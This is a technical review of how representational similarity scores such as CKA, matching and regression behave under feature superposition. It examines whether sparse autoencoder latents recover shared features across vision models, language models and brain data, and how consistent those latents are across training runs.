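The reason lies in the differences between sparse inputs. If two inputs each have at most $K$ active features, their difference involves at most $2K$. If the mixing never maps such a difference to zero, no two sparse inputs can produce the same activity, and the activity determines the features. The restricted isometry property is a stronger version of this condition, which also keeps recovery stable under noise:

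$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2\le\|zA\|^2\le(1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2\qquad\text{for every } z \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

Here $z$ is a row of feature strengths. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives $\delta<\sqrt2-1$ (about 0.41) as a sufficient condition for stable recovery.

Longon and colleagues use the same threshold but state the condition for vectors with $K$ active features, which is too weak. For $K=1$, this only requires each feature's direction vector to have a length near 1, so two features could have identical directions and no method could distinguish them.

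The recovery method finds the feature strengths that reproduce the activity with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the stripes network, the activity (1, 1) could come from disc and red at strength 1 each, with a sum of 2, or from stripes alone at 1.41. The method returns stripes, which is correct if only one feature was active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical theorem that a suitable mixing matrix lets every $K$-sparse input be recovered exactly from a number of neurons proportional to $K\log(F/K)$.

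If both networks' mixing matrices meet the condition, exact recovery gives the same table $Z$ for both, so every score computed on the recovered features is perfect. Longon and colleagues state this result for matching, again up to sign flips. The flips don't matter if features can't be negative, as with latents after a ReLU.

The narrow candidate in the ranking example has 150 neurons, which is $K\ln(F/K)$ for 50 active features out of 1,000. Liu and colleagues caution that the true threshold may differ from this number by a constant factor, so 150 neurons is a rough estimate and may not be enough for recovery.

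### What a sparse autoencoder lacks

Compressed sensing assumes a powerful decoder, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have. Minimizing the sum of absolute values is a nonlinear search over all features at once, whereas a standard SAE encoder computes one dot product per latent and then applies a threshold. Vompa therefore places both ReLU and TopK SAEs in the linear-decoding regime.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 features are active at strength 1, each feature has a random direction of unit length among 150 neurons, and the encoder reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. Each active feature adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{150}$ to the reading of every other feature. Together, the 50 active features add an error of about $\sqrt{50/150}=0.58$. The 950 inactive features should have readings of 0, but about 40 will have readings above 1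 by chance. Keeping the 50 largest readings would select more inactive features than active ones.

Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs more neurons in general. To read every feature accurately on every $K$-sparse input, the number of neurons must grow almost as $K^2$, not as $K$, and adding a bias and an activation function to the decoder doesn't help much. Their requirement covers the worst possible combination of active features. Vompa asks only that reading succeed with high probability for a given set of active features and random feature directions. Without noise, it is then enough to have

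$$N\ge\frac{2K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2F}{p}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed and $p$ is the probability of failure. This grows only in proportion to $K$, but the constants are large. For 1,000 features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 490 neurons for five active features and 4,900 for fifty. Vompa calls the bound conservative, and a trained network may arrange its features better than at random. Still, a network can hold features that a nonlinear search would find and an ordinary SAE would miss.

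Vompa notes that the classical guarantees also assume a known mixing matrix. An SAE receives only the activity and has to learn the features' directions and strengths together, so even with a perfect decoder, it could still have the wrong directions.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which only one dictionary of features is correct. It compares the true features with any other dictionary that reproduces the activity exactly and keeps sparse combinations distinguishable. If every combination of $K$ features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, an alternative with no more active features per input must be the true dictionary in a different order. An alternative with fewer features overall must activate at least twice as many on some inputs. In practice, no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations,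 since 50 features out of 1,000 can combine in about $10^{85}$ ways.

Their second theorem is closer to practice, because it allows a dictionary that is too small and only approximately reproduces the activity. Such a dictionary still recovers the most common features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. For a dictionary of size $m$, the theorem guarantees recovery of every feature with

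$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the features for which the dictionary has no room. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only as $\sqrt m$, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees ten times as many. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery than this in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary has the right sparsity and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, and it doesn't show that training will achieve either.

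Both theorems fail for features that always occur together. If every disc in the data is red and every red thing is a disc, the two directions appear in the activity only as a sum. No method can split that sum correctly from the activity alone. The second theorem therefore requires each feature to appear without each of the others on some minimum share of its inputs.

A milder problem arises when one feature implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the strengths of dog and poodle, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for their directions. For any $\lambda\ge0$,

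$$z_1a_1+z_2a_2=(z_1+\lambda z_2)\,a_1+z_2\,(a_2-\lambda a_1)$$

Both sides are equally sparse and reproduce the same activity. The dog latent is active on the same inputs either way, but its strength on poodles depends on $\lambda$. If SAEs for two networks learn different values of $\lambda$, their dog latents will correlate at less than 1 even though both have found the right feature. Peng and colleagues prove, under further conditions, that a large enough dictionary correctly identifies when both features are active, but this doesn't guarantee that it recovers their exact strengths.

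Liu and colleagues point out that two features may be separable in one network but not in the other, and argue that this should count as a real difference between the networks. Failure to recover a feature therefore isn't always the method's fault. The theory doesn't determine how much of the lost similarity an SAE can restore in practice, which can only be measured in experiments with trained SAEs.

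### How much of this applies to real networks?

The derivations assume that networks mix their features linearly and have more features than neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence for these assumptions ample in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. The derivations also assume whitened features and independent mixing, which are harder to defend, and both lower the predicted scores.

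Real features co-occur and differ in strength. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to survive this, but leave the size of the effect to future work. For random Gaussian mixing, one can repeat the CKA calculation with features that have any covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{N}{N+D+1},\qquad D=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

Here $D$ is the participation ratio of the features, which equals $F$ when the features are whitened. If 1,000 features co-occur so strongly that their variance is effectively spread over 50 directions ($D=50$), two networks of 100 neurons should have a CKA of 0.66 instead of 0.09, and a semi-matching score of about 0.35 instead of 0.08. The prediction of near-zero scores applies only to nearly independent features. But a CKA of 0.66 would mostly reflect a few strong combinations of features and give little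 information about the many weak ones.

Two networks may also mix their features in similar ways. Suppose that corresponding entries of the two mixing matrices correlate at $r$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx r^2+(1-r^2)\,\frac{N}{N+F+1}$$

and with 100 neurons and 1,000 whitened features, $r=0.5$ is enough to raise CKA from 0.09 to 0.32. Rotation tests have found that convolutional networks often share axes more than chance would produce, which would be unlikely if their mixing were fully independent. Liu and colleagues also mention evidence from neuroscience that the tuning of some visual neurons, including face-selective cells, is much the same across individuals and even species. Prominent features may thus reliably get neurons of their own, in which case superposition would mainly hide the less prominent ones.

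The most direct evidence on mixing comes from small artificial networks, where the weights are visible. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, from different random weights, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs, and some features counted more than others in the training loss. Using only the features that both networks in a pair represented well, they compared each neuron's weights on those features with the weights of neurons in the other network. Almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5.

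That result rules out nearly identical arrangements, but the arrangements could still be partly similar. If the weights of the 32-neuron networks were unrelated Gaussian noise, the best match would average about 0.26, so some of the matches below 0.5 may still be better than chance. In large networks, the true features are unknown, so nobody can check the arrangement directly. Longon and colleagues accept that such networks may converge on similar arrangements.

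A different objection is that the low scores are correct. CKA measures whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar, and in the examples above they don't. Liu and colleagues agree that the metrics are not flawed, and say they measure something other than whether the features are the same. The difference in geometry can also affect what the networks compute. Each neuron in the next layer receives a single weighted sum of the activity, so interference limits which features it can pick out, and two networks with different interference will tend to mix up different features. Geometry therefore matters for predicting whether a linear readout trained on one network would carry over to another, and someone with that goal may be right to prefer the wide candidate with 70% overlap.

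Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models score as more alike because they compress their features less, so compression lowers their scores less. But wider layers also raise scores by chance, and calibrating against shuffled inputs removed much of the rise in CKA between vision and language models as they get larger. This calibration corrects for chance but not for compression, so only the rise that remains could be evidence for their explanation.

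They also cite as support the finding that the trend in nearest-neighbor agreement remained after calibration, because they take linear projections to preserve local neighborhoods while distorting global distances. They don't derive this claim. A random projection changes short and long distances by about the same percentage, so the argument would need some further property of real features, such as tight clusters of inputs. Training networks of several widths on artificial data with a fixed set of known features would be a better test. If compression explains the trend, calibrated scores on the neurons should rise with width even among networks that have learned all the features.

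## Computing the scores on learned latents instead of neurons

If two networks score low because they pack the same features into their neurons differently, the score should rise once the features are unpacked. Longon et al. and Liu et al. tested this by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and computing the scores on their latents. The scores mostly rose, but SAEs also change the activity in other ways, some of which can raise a score too.

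### The procedure

These steps follow Longon and colleagues, who used TopK SAEs:

1. Pick a layer in each network and set some inputs aside (20% in their toy experiments).
2. Train one SAE per network on the remaining inputs. Train the SAEs separately, with the same settings.
3. Run the held-out inputs through each network and then through its SAE's encoder. The values left after TopK and a ReLU form the new response matrix.
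4. Delete every latent that stays silent in any fold, and note how many this removes.
5. On the same folds, score neurons against neurons, latents against latents, and one network's latents against the other's neurons.
6. Repeat step 5 with an untrained SAE of the same size, whose weights are still random.

For image classifiers, they trained each SAE for 300 passes over its network's activations on the ImageNet training images. To keep latents from dying, they added a second loss that trains latents inactive for 32 steps to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

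Step 6 controls for width and sparsity. Latents are more numerous than neurons and mostly zero, and either property could change a score even if no features were found. In the matching experiments, the control compares the random latents of one network with the trained latents of the other. In the regression experiments, it uses the random latents to predict the other network's neurons.

### Why matching needs latents on both sides

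Suppose an SAE recovers the features of network a perfectly, though in an arbitrary order. Its latents are then $\hat Z_a = Z\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix. The neurons of network b are $Y_b = ZA_b$, so

$$Y_b=\hat Z_a\,(\Pi^\top A_b)$$

Network b's neurons are weighted sums of a's latents, and regression can find the weights however b mixes its features. Matching learns no weights and compares only one latent with one neuron, and a neuron that mixes several features can't correlate perfectly with any of them.

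The earlier example of 12 features stored in shifted pairs shows the difference. Each network has six neurons, and the latents here are perfect.

| First network → second network | Soft matching | Regression $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| neurons → neurons | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| latents → neurons | 0.71 | 1 |
| neurons → latents | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| latents → latents | 1 | 1 |

Using latents for only one of the two networks can lower a matching score. If the second network were an exact copy of the first, comparing neurons with neurons would give a score of 1, but comparing latents with neurons would give only 0.71.

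Regression is convenient for comparing artificial networks with brains because it needs an SAE only for the artificial network. Longon and colleagues consider it impractical to train an SAE on brain recordings because there are too few of them.

Before its threshold, an SAE's encoder only takes weighted sums of neurons. A regression on these sums can't beat a regression on the neurons themselves, apart from effects of the ridge penalty. Any other gain in regression must come from the thresholding by TopK and the ReLU.

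### Toy models with known features

The toy models are the pairs of small autoencoders that store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each computes

$$\hat z = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top z)+b$$

and the neurons are the values after the ReLU, so their mixing isn't exactly linear. Longon and colleagues generated 10.24 million inputs and gave each SAE 64 latents, one per feature.

With 16 and 32 neurons, soft matching rose sharply when latents replaced neurons. With 8 neurons, it fell. Semi-matching gave much the same results.

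The researchers suspect that the 8-neuron models scored low because the two copies stored different features. Another check supports this. They found the neuron and the latent that correlated best with each true feature, and on average the latents correlated better at all three sizes, including 8 neurons. So the smallest SAEs brought the activity closer to the true features, but the two copies' latents still agreed less than their neurons had. This would happen if each copy had kept a different selection of features.

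The fixed number of latents probably made the drop worse. If a network stores far fewer than 64 features, its SAE has surplus latents, and soft matching has to pair those too. A toy model's weights show which features it stores, so one could rescore only the latents for features that both copies store. If the score then rose above the neuron score, differences in which features the copies store would explain the drop.

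With 32 neurons, both copies stored nearly all 64 features, and the latent score approached 1 without reaching it. Longon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the SAEs' reconstruction errors and to limits on what an SAE can separate.

### Image classifiers

The researchers then trained two copies each of ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. The table shows how the scores changed when latents replaced neurons in both networks.

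| Networks compared | Soft matching | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models, 8 neurons | fell | fell |
| Toy models, 16 neurons | rose | fell |
| Toy models, 32 neurons | rose | rose |
| ResNet50, intermediate layer | fell | fell |
| ResNet50, deep layer | rose | fell |
| ViT-B/16, both layers | rose | fell |

Longon and colleagues explain the matching results for ResNet50 by layer depth. Deep layers represent complex features that each occur in few images, which makes them the easiest to superimpose. Intermediate layers may represent simpler features that already have their own neurons, in which case an SAE has few superimposed features to separate and adds errors.

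A simpler explanation also fits. Kapoor and colleagues found that the neurons of two ResNet50 copies match less well in deeper layers. Suppose that separately trained SAEs produce latents with a matching score of 0.4 in every layer, regardless of the amount of superposition. Replacing neurons with latents would then lower the score in layers where neurons match well and raise it where they match poorly. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an estimate of superposition in each layer that doesn't depend on the matching score.

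Matching can genuinely rise without superposition. The two-neuron networks a and b have no more features than neurons, but their neurons match at only 0.71 because b is a rotated copy of a. If an SAE for each network found the disc and red directions, the latents would match at 1. Matching improves whenever a method replaces each network's own axes with axes determined by the data, and SAEs are only one such method. Regression is a better test of superposition in this respect because it already ignores rotations and other invertible linear maps.

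### Regression between networks

Longon and colleagues used ridge regression. They list the candidate penalties as the integers from −8 to 8, which are presumably exponents of ten, since a negative penalty makes no sense. In both the toy models and the image classifiers, the latents of one copy generally predicted the other copy's neurons better than the first copy's neurons did. This would be expected if the copies share features but distribute them differently across their neurons.

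Regression from latents to latents gave lower scores than regression from neurons to neurons everywhere except in the 32-neuron toy model. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, because the latents would predict each other perfectly if both SAEs had recovered the same features. Longon and colleagues suggest that the errors of two imperfect SAEs add up, and that the extra latents on both sides introduce spurious dimensions.

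Another likely cause is that latents are harder to predict than neurons. TopK keeps only the k largest latents, so a small change in the activity can switch a latent off entirely. Suppose one latent in each network fires on 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, and 70% of those inputs are the same. The two latents correlate at only about 0.70, even if a person would describe them identically.

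The comparison also changes both the predictors and their targets, since neurons predict neurons in one case and latents predict latents in the other. It would be more informative to add a test of how well a's neurons predict b's latents. If a's latents predicted them better than a's neurons do, unpacking the source would have helped here too, and the low scores would come from the difficulty of the targets.

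Matching can rise in the same layers where latent-to-latent regression falls, because the regression correlation is only an upper limit for the matching score. The best single latent can't predict a target better than the best weighted sum of all latents. With neurons, the gap between the two scores is large, because many neurons together predict a target that no single neuron matches. Switching to latents narrows the gap by raising the matching score and lowering the regression correlation.

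### Predicting brain activity

Longon and colleagues used brain data from the four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. They predicted the responses of the 7,000 to 9,000 voxels in each person's high-level ventral stream from the last block of publicly available versions of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. In the first participant, replacing neurons with latents improved the regression score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16. The other three participants showed similar patterns.

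The SAEs were not trained on brain data, and Longon and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the latents are closer to what the brain represents. If both layers held the same number of features, the narrower layer should gain more from unpacking, since it would have to pack them more tightly. But the ResNet50 layer, with 2,048 neurons, gained four times as much as the ViT layer, with 768. Width alone doesn't explain this result. The two layers may hold different numbers of features, or their SAEs may differ in quality.

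Latents have given no such gain for language. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, predicted the brain responses of eight people who listened to 200 sentences, using either the 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream in the language model Gemma-2-2B or the latents of one of two SAEs. The latents of a Matryoshka SAE, about 32,000 in nested sets from general to specific, predicted the voxels about as well as the residual stream did. A JumpReLU SAE, which has about 16,400 latents and gives each its own learned threshold, did somewhat worse.

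This doesn't refute the results for vision. Lepori and colleagues fitted each regression on about 160 sentences, far fewer than the coordinates in the residual stream. With so few inputs, the model's width doesn't limit the regression, so unpacking helps less. They also averaged each latent over all the tokens in a sentence and selected a small set of latents for each voxel, about 18 on average for the Matryoshka SAE. Predictions from so few latents are much easier to interpret, which is a good reason to use latents even when accuracy stays the same.

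For vision, other ways of re-encoding activity may work better than an SAE. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports that a method that breaks visual features into prototypes predicted brain scans better than an SAE trained on the same vision model, DINOv3. Better brain prediction with SAE latents is therefore weak evidence that they in particular are the right units.

### Artificial features and two kinds of SAE

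Liu and colleagues first trained two kinds of TopK SAE on synthetic data whose features they knew. They generated 8,192 inputs with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time.

The first kind was supervised. Training showed it the true features and minimized the error in recovering them:

$$\hat z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ey)+b\big),\qquad y=Dz,\qquad \text{loss}=\|z-\hat z\|^2$$

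Here $D$ packs the features into neurons, and $E$ unpacks them. Training adjusted both, so the packing adapted to what the encoder could recover. Over 50 random seeds, the recovered features gave alignment scores near 1 when there were more than $K\ln(F/K)$ neurons, or about 111 neurons for 32 active features and 177 for 64. The scores on the neurons stayed low. This confirms that neuron scores can be low even when an SAE can recover the features, though ordinary networks may not pack their features in a way that makes them as easy to recover.

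The second kind was unsupervised and used only the neurons, as in any real application. The researchers trained one SAE per network, independently, and scored the latents with linear regression, which ignores their order. Above the same threshold, the scores were much higher than those for neurons and approached the supervised ones. Below it, all the scores got worse.

These unsupervised SAEs had advantages they would lack in practice. They had exactly as many latents as there were features, $k$ equaled the true number of active features, and the features were all about equally common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* how much depends on the features being equally common and on the type of SAE. They packed 3,200 features, 20 of them active on average, into 100 neurons and also gave their SAEs the correct size and sparsity. They compared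 the SAEs' decoder directions with the true feature directions.

| SAE type | Features found, all equally common | Features found, very unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the frequencies were unequal, the most common feature appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, and the SAEs found almost only the most common features. All four types still explained about 71% of the variance in that setting, so an SAE could reconstruct well without finding most of the features. Liu and colleagues succeeded with TopK and equally common features, which corresponds to the one favorable cell of this table.

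An alignment score depends on the latents' values, so finding the right directions isn't enough. An SAE with a nearly perfect dictionary can still often activate the wrong latents, because active features interfere with the readings of the others.

### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues then studied the pretrained image encoders DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions. For 50,000 ImageNet images, they recorded the vector that summarizes the image at each layer. For every pair of layers a and b, they trained SAEs with twice as many latents as neurons and $k=64$ on 40,000 of the images, and computed scores on the other 10,000. For most of the 630 pairs, linear regression predicted b's neurons at least as well from a's latents as from a's neurons.

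Their abstract also mentions SAEs for language models, but the experiments cover only vision encoders, as their section on limitations confirms.

Many of the 630 pairs probably don't compare DINO with CLIP. Liu and colleagues recorded activity at two places per layer in CLIP and one place per layer in DINO. If both models have 12 layers, that makes 36 recording places, which form exactly 630 pairs. Of these, 288 would compare DINO with CLIP, and 342 would compare two places in the same model. The pairs also overlap, since each recording place appears in 35 of them, so they are much weaker evidence than 630 independent comparisons would be.

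A more serious problem is that the researchers trained the two SAEs together. The loss was

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i,j\in\{a,b\}}\big\|y_i-D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_j\,y_j)\big\|^2$$

up to averaging. When $j=a$ and $i=b$, this is the error made in predicting network b's neurons from network a's latents by a linear map. The score measures the same thing on new images. Training therefore prepared a's latents for the test that they later took.

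Together, a's encoder, the threshold and b's decoder form a small nonlinear network that learns to predict b from a. The baseline is a linear regression from a's neurons. If there is any nonlinear relation between the two models, the network will usually predict b better than the baseline does, whether or not either model uses superposition. Testing on held-out images rules out memorization of particular images, but the improvement could still come from the network's nonlinearity.

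As a positive control, Liu and colleagues used the latents to predict the SAE's reconstructions of b's activity instead of the activity itself. These reconstructions are in superposition by construction, and the latents again did better than the neurons for most pairs. But the reconstructions are weighted sums of latents that training had pushed to agree across the two networks, so the control has the same problem.

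Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar loss to build one dictionary for three vision models, so that a single latent could be visualized in all of them. They write that their method "imposes concept alignment" during training and finds shared representations that SAEs trained on single models don't. Joint training is useful for translating between models, but it makes the alignment of the latents partly a product of training. To measure how much two networks have in common, each SAE should be trained only on its own network's activity, as in Longon and colleagues' experiments and Liu and colleagues' unsupervised ones.

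### Could wider, nonlinear latents explain the gains?

Separate training does not rule out another explanation. Latents are a nonlinear function of the activity, so a regression on them can capture relations that a regression on the neurons misses.

Suppose the input to two networks is an arrow that can point in any direction $\theta$. Network a has two neurons, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Network b has a neuron with activity $\cos 2\theta$, which depends on the tilt of the arrow's shaft but not on which end has the head. If all directions are equally common, linear regression from a's neurons to this neuron gives an $R^2$ of 0.

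An SAE for network a might learn four latents, which respond to right, left, up and down:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-\cos\theta),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\sin\theta),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-\sin\theta)$$

At most two of the four latents are active at a time, and together they reconstruct a's activity perfectly. Adding the first two and subtracting the other two gives $|\cos\theta|-|\sin\theta|$, which is nearly proportional to $\cos2\theta$. Regression from the latents has an $R^2$ of 0.99. Network a's two neurons represented one continuous quantity, not four separate features, and the SAE divided that quantity into four parts.

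Comparing with an untrained SAE would reveal the cause in this case, because a dozen ReLU latents with random directions would predict b's neuron about as well. If a trained SAE doesn't beat this random control, we can't conclude anything about features from its score.

But an untrained SAE is easy to beat, because its random latents may predict the other network badly simply from having lost information about their own network, rather than from lacking the right features. TopK discards most of the encoder's output, and without training, nothing ensures that the part it keeps describes the activity well. One remedy is to add the latents to the neurons instead of replacing them, and to compare the results for random and trained latents. Both sets of predictors then include all the information in the neurons.

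### Does the SAE find features or build them?

Longon and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs may be constructing new representations, and that they can't directly check a real network's features. The four latents for the arrow are an example of such construction. An SAE must describe any activity with a few active latents, so it will produce a sparse code whether or not the network uses one.

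Korznikov and colleagues provide harder baselines than an untrained SAE. They train an SAE as usual but keep part of it random:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent fires stay random, while its threshold and decoder direction are learned.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

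Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 neurons. By the usual tests of SAE quality, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90 on an automated test of how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. For recognizing a concept, such as a text's topic, from a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. The researchers attribute the second result partly to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

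The soft-frozen results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can turn toward it until their cosine is 0.6, so training can still partly discover the feature. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner test, and it fell further short of the fully trained SAE. In one comparison of JumpReLU SAEs, the fully frozen version explained 58% of the variance, against 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the fully trained one. In at least one setting, though, the fully frozen version matched a fully trained SAE at recognizing concepts from single latents.

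Korznikov and colleagues didn't compute alignment between networks, so their results don't show how much of Longon and colleagues' gains a frozen SAE would reproduce. But the baselines are easy to add, and each comparison below would rule out a different explanation.

| If separately trained latents do better than... | ...at this task | then this explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| neurons plus untrained latents | predicting the other network's neurons | width and thresholding alone |
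| latents from a frozen-decoder SAE | predicting the other network's neurons | any sparse code fitted to the activity would do |
| independent components, no more than there are neurons | matching across networks | data-determined axes suffice, without extra features |

Independent components, in the last row, are directions chosen so that the activity along each is as statistically independent of the others as possible. They can undo a rotation, but there can't be more of them than neurons, so they can't fully separate features in superposition.

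The frozen decoder is the most useful single control for the regression results. A fair comparison requires increasing the number of active latents in the frozen SAE until it reconstructs its own network as well as the trained SAE does. Both codes then hold about the same amount of information and differ mainly in whether their directions were learned. If they predict the other network's neurons equally well, the learned directions contributed nothing to the gain.

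To measure how much the method raises scores by itself, one can draw new activations for both networks from a joint normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the real activations. The neurons' correlations, linear CKA and linear regression scores stay the same, apart from sampling error. Because the best possible prediction between jointly normal variables is linear, latents can't truly improve on neurons in regression, and a gain on held-out samples would point to a flaw in the procedure, such as a badly chosen ridge penalty. Matching scores could still rise, even though this activity contains no sparse features. One would subtract that rise from the rise on real activations before crediting the rest to features.

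## Checking whether matched latents are shared features

Suppose the latents of two language models match at an average correlation of 0.45. The models may represent different features, or the two SAEs may decompose the same features differently. To separate these causes, one can train two SAEs on the same layer of the same network, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The network's features are then the same, so any score below 1 is due to the SAEs. The score between these two SAEs is the ceiling against which to judge a comparison between models.

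### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on a feed-forward layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents one-to-one twice, once by the cosine similarity of the decoder directions and once by that of the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

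*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that SAE training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier GPT-2 results with overlaps above 90%, but those SAEs were smaller and used a ReLU instead of TopK. In their own tests, overlap fell as they added latents or raised $k$, and rose with longer training.

They then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have been unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore be far more likely to recur than others.

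In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs. This is more than Paulo and Belrose found, but these SAEs had half as many latents and the encoder directions didn't have to match. The table shows how the results varied with the type of SAE.

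| SAE type | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with size penalty, about 62 active | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK, 32 active | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK, 64 active | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK, 80 active | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU, about 93 active | 90% | 60% | 4% |

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The share of TopK latents that almost never recur leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

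### An average consistency of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent an SAE's latents are, and propose a measure called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with $L$ latents each and decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$ of unit length, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1L\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big|d_i^\top d'_{\pi(i)}\big|$$

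This is one-to-one matching with absolute cosines in place of correlations. Despite its name, it doesn't use the latents' activations. It also counts two opposite directions as a perfect match, which is questionable for latents that can't be negative.

Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, reached a PW-MCC of 0.80. This score is consistent with the finding that many latents fail to recur, since the average would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.40. These SAEs seem to agree better than Paulo and Belrose's, since 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58. But Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is better evidence of what SAEs can reach than of what they typically reach.

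Latents that fire often were more consistent:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| more than 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose found the same at the extremes of firing frequency, but in the middle range, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that recurred in every run. Frequency is therefore an imperfect guide to which latents to trust.

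The studies also disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues find TopK SAEs more consistent than ordinary ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose find the opposite, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs rarely fired, which lowered the average consistency score. Studies should therefore report the number of rarely firing latents and the variance explained alongside any consistency score.

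Consistency between runs is also different from correctness. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 features. The learned directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. They attribute the gap to the many equally good ways of using the extra latents. Part of it also arises because the first score is an average over the 80 best latents, while the second is an average over all 160. If those 80 latents matched across runs at 0.95, an average of 0.59 for the other 80 would bring the overall score down to 0.77.

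### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent that doesn't recur may still describe something real. Paulo and Belrose found one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given a short description of this latent could predict with 87% accuracy whether it would fire on a text, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have been wrong to conclude that the network lacks this feature.

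Gerasimov and colleagues explain this instability geometrically. The decoder directions of unstable latents lie mostly in a smaller part of activation space than those of stable latents. This part is much the same from run to run, but each SAE seems to divide it up differently. They reproduced the effect in artificial 32-dimensional data, where 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. That is roughly the chance that two random directions in a plane have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

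This suggests that comparing subspaces can find agreement where latent-by-latent matching finds none. However, Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial example shows only that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

The unstable latents also matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often. Even so, removing the stable latents harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. A matching score that weights all latents equally may therefore understate how much of the important content two SAEs share. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

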